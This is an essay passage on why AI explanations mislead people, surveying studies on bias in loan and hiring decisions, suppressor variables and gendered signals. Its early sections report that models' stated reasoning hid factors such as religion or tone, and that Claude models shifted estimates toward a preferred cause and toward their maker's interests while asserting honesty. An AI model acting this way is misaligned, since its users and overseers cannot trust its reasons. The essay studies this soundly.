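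In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. They made two versions of each application that differed in one respect, then compared the models' decisions on the two. In one loan application, they changed only a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version, citing the applicant's debt relative to income, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debt. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the change of religion reversed a decision, the reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

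The method also found influences that nobody had thought to look for. Gemma 3 27B approved loans 4.4 percentage points more often when the application had a formal tone, but its reasoning rarely cited the tone. Someone who learned lending from these explanations would learn about debt and credit but not that tone had affected the decision. They would also get contradictory lessons about how much debt is acceptable.

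Tests that plant hints now reveal less, because recent models often ignore the hints. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether models' own preferences affect their answers. In one task, a model estimated a quantity such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. The threshold was the model's median estimate without the bet, so the estimates of a model that ignored the bet would fall on the good side about half the time.

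Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates on the good side of the threshold about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so about 58% of the time. Gemini's reasoning often contained admissions that the bet had influenced the estimate, while Claude's often contained assurances that the estimate was honest, even as the model revised it until it crossed the threshold.

The bet is artificial, but a more realistic question gave a similar result. Claude models gave a lower probability that the "AI bubble" would pop when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, Claude's maker, than in OpenAI. Betley and colleagues warn against using their results to rank models, because they developed most of the tasks on Claude. They could also read only summaries of the reasoning for many models. When they checked Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning on the betting task, they found the influence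 acknowledged even less often than in the summaries.

A written reason can still be useful if people can check it, as some could with the LSAT questions, but it is weak evidence of what the AI used.

### Faithful explanations of signals people shouldn't copy

A correct explanation of a good rule can still mislead. Suppose an AI measures flicker on the face and in the background of a video. Bad lighting makes both flicker, while manipulation affects only the face, so the AI subtracts the background flicker from the face flicker. Background flicker alone is unrelated to whether a video is fake, but an attribution would correctly show it counting against a fake. A viewer might then wrongly conclude that videos with flickering backgrounds tend to be genuine. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) calls this kind of signal a suppressor variable and reports that several popular attribution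 methods consistently assign importance to such signals.

People may also mistake something that predicts an outcome for its cause. Wan and colleagues ran a field experiment at a European public employment agency, where counsellors rated people's risk of long-term unemployment with an AI's help. An explanation might show that being 56 or older raised someone's predicted risk. This describes how the AI made its prediction, but a counsellor could easily take it to mean that age itself keeps people out of work. The mistake does little harm if the counsellor is only predicting who will struggle, but it matters more when choosing how to help, because the real cause might be outdated skills, which training could fix.

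In the experiment, counsellors at three job centres saw the six signals that had contributed most to the AI's rating, and counsellors at three other centres did not. The explanations made counsellors more confident in their final rating when they listed signals the counsellors already treated as important. With only six centres, other differences between them could have affected the result. But the result fits the confirmation effect among the property experts. The extra confidence also gives counsellors less reason to ask whether a familiar signal is really a cause.

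Other signals may predict well but be illegal or unethical to use. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) tested 29 language models and found that they favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. A faithful explanation would reveal this to a recruiter, who might object or might adopt the same preferences. People also use such signals without an AI's influence, as the deepfake data suggested for skin colour.

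### What people do when they see a gendered signal

*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, tested how people react to such a signal. In the study, 600 people judged whether each of 14 short biographies belonged to a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations, six of which were wrong. All six mistakes matched gender stereotypes, with the AI labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

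The researchers trained two AIs that agreed on all 14 biographies. One used words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", while the other used words that predict gender, such as "husband" and "wife". One group of people saw LIME highlights from the first AI, another saw highlights from the second, and a third saw none. Both AIs were simple enough that the highlights accurately showed which words they used.

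| Highlighted words | Accuracy | Recommendations overridden | Gender gap in teachers labelled professors | Gender gap in professors labelled teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5% | 40.4% | 19.0 points | 19.3 points |
| Job-related | 56.9% | 39.0% | 19.9 points | 24.1 points |
| Gendered | 58.0% | 43.5% | 16.2 points | 9.7 points |

The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. People who saw gendered highlights overrode the AI more often than people who saw job-related ones, but they were no better at spotting its mistakes. They mostly went against the stereotype by labelling more women as professors and more men as teachers, whether or not that was correct.

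About half of the large apparent gain in fairness in the last column came from extra mistakes about men. With gendered highlights, participants wrongly labelled 36.6% of female professors as teachers, down from 41.3% without highlights, and 26.9% of male professors, up from 21.9%. Schoeffer and colleagues also chose biographies on which the AI's mistakes followed the stereotype, so overriding the AI against the stereotype was bound to narrow the gap between men and women. If an AI had used gender to correct an existing bias, overriding it could have made decisions less fair.

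The job-related highlights may be the greater concern. They looked reasonable, and people who saw them corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes about male teachers (33.0%, compared with 41.1% without highlights). But the AI's recommendations were the same ones that other participants saw with gendered highlights. So an explanation can be faithful and list only acceptable words while the AI's errors still affect men and women unequally.

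Explanations that address fairness directly may work better. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that such explanations made people's parole decisions fairer.

### Telling good signals from bad ones

An explanation that is good enough to teach a valid signal will also teach an invalid one, because explanations of the two look the same. The property experts moved about a quarter of the way towards the SHAP values they saw. Suppose an AI correctly adds 30 for a balcony, and an agent who has been adding 10 moves a quarter of the way, to 15. Suppose the AI also adds 20 when a listing contains the word "sunny", because of an accident in its training data. If the agent used to ignore that word and again moves a quarter of the way, she now wrongly adds 5.

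People's existing beliefs are a poor guide to which parts of an explanation they should adopt. The signals most worth teaching are the ones people have missed, so a valid new signal may seem as odd as a coincidental one, while a stereotype may seem plausible because it is familiar. Explanations can also be shaped to steer people, who generally don't notice, as Li and Yin found in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*.

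People therefore need evidence from outside the explanation, and the kind they need depends on the question.

| Question | What would help answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the AI use this signal? | Changing the signal and running the AI again |
| Does it predict the outcome elsewhere? | Outcomes from a later period or another place |
| Would changing it change the outcome? | A randomised trial, or knowledge of how the signal produces the outcome |
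| May people use it? | Law and ethical judgment |

Outcome data can confirm a bad signal, even though they are the most obvious check. In the pneumonia example, new records from the same hospital would again show fewer deaths among patients with asthma, because the hospital would still be treating them fastest. The signal would probably fail only at a hospital that treated these patients no faster than others. A doctor who knows that asthma makes breathing problems more dangerous would suspect that something else explains the pattern.

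People won't notice small effects just by seeing an AI's decisions. A loan officer who reads a few dozen of Claude Sonnet 4's decisions could not notice a 3.7-percentage-point difference in approval rates between religious groups. Someone has to run the paired test on many cases and tell the officer the result.

Testing one signal at a time can also miss substitutes for that signal. Replacing "she" with "he" in a biography shows whether the AI uses pronouns, but not whether it uses "dance" or "engineering", two of the words that Schoeffer and colleagues' second AI could use because they are correlated with gender. To find out whether such words lead to unequal treatment, an employer also has to compare the AI's error rates for men and women.
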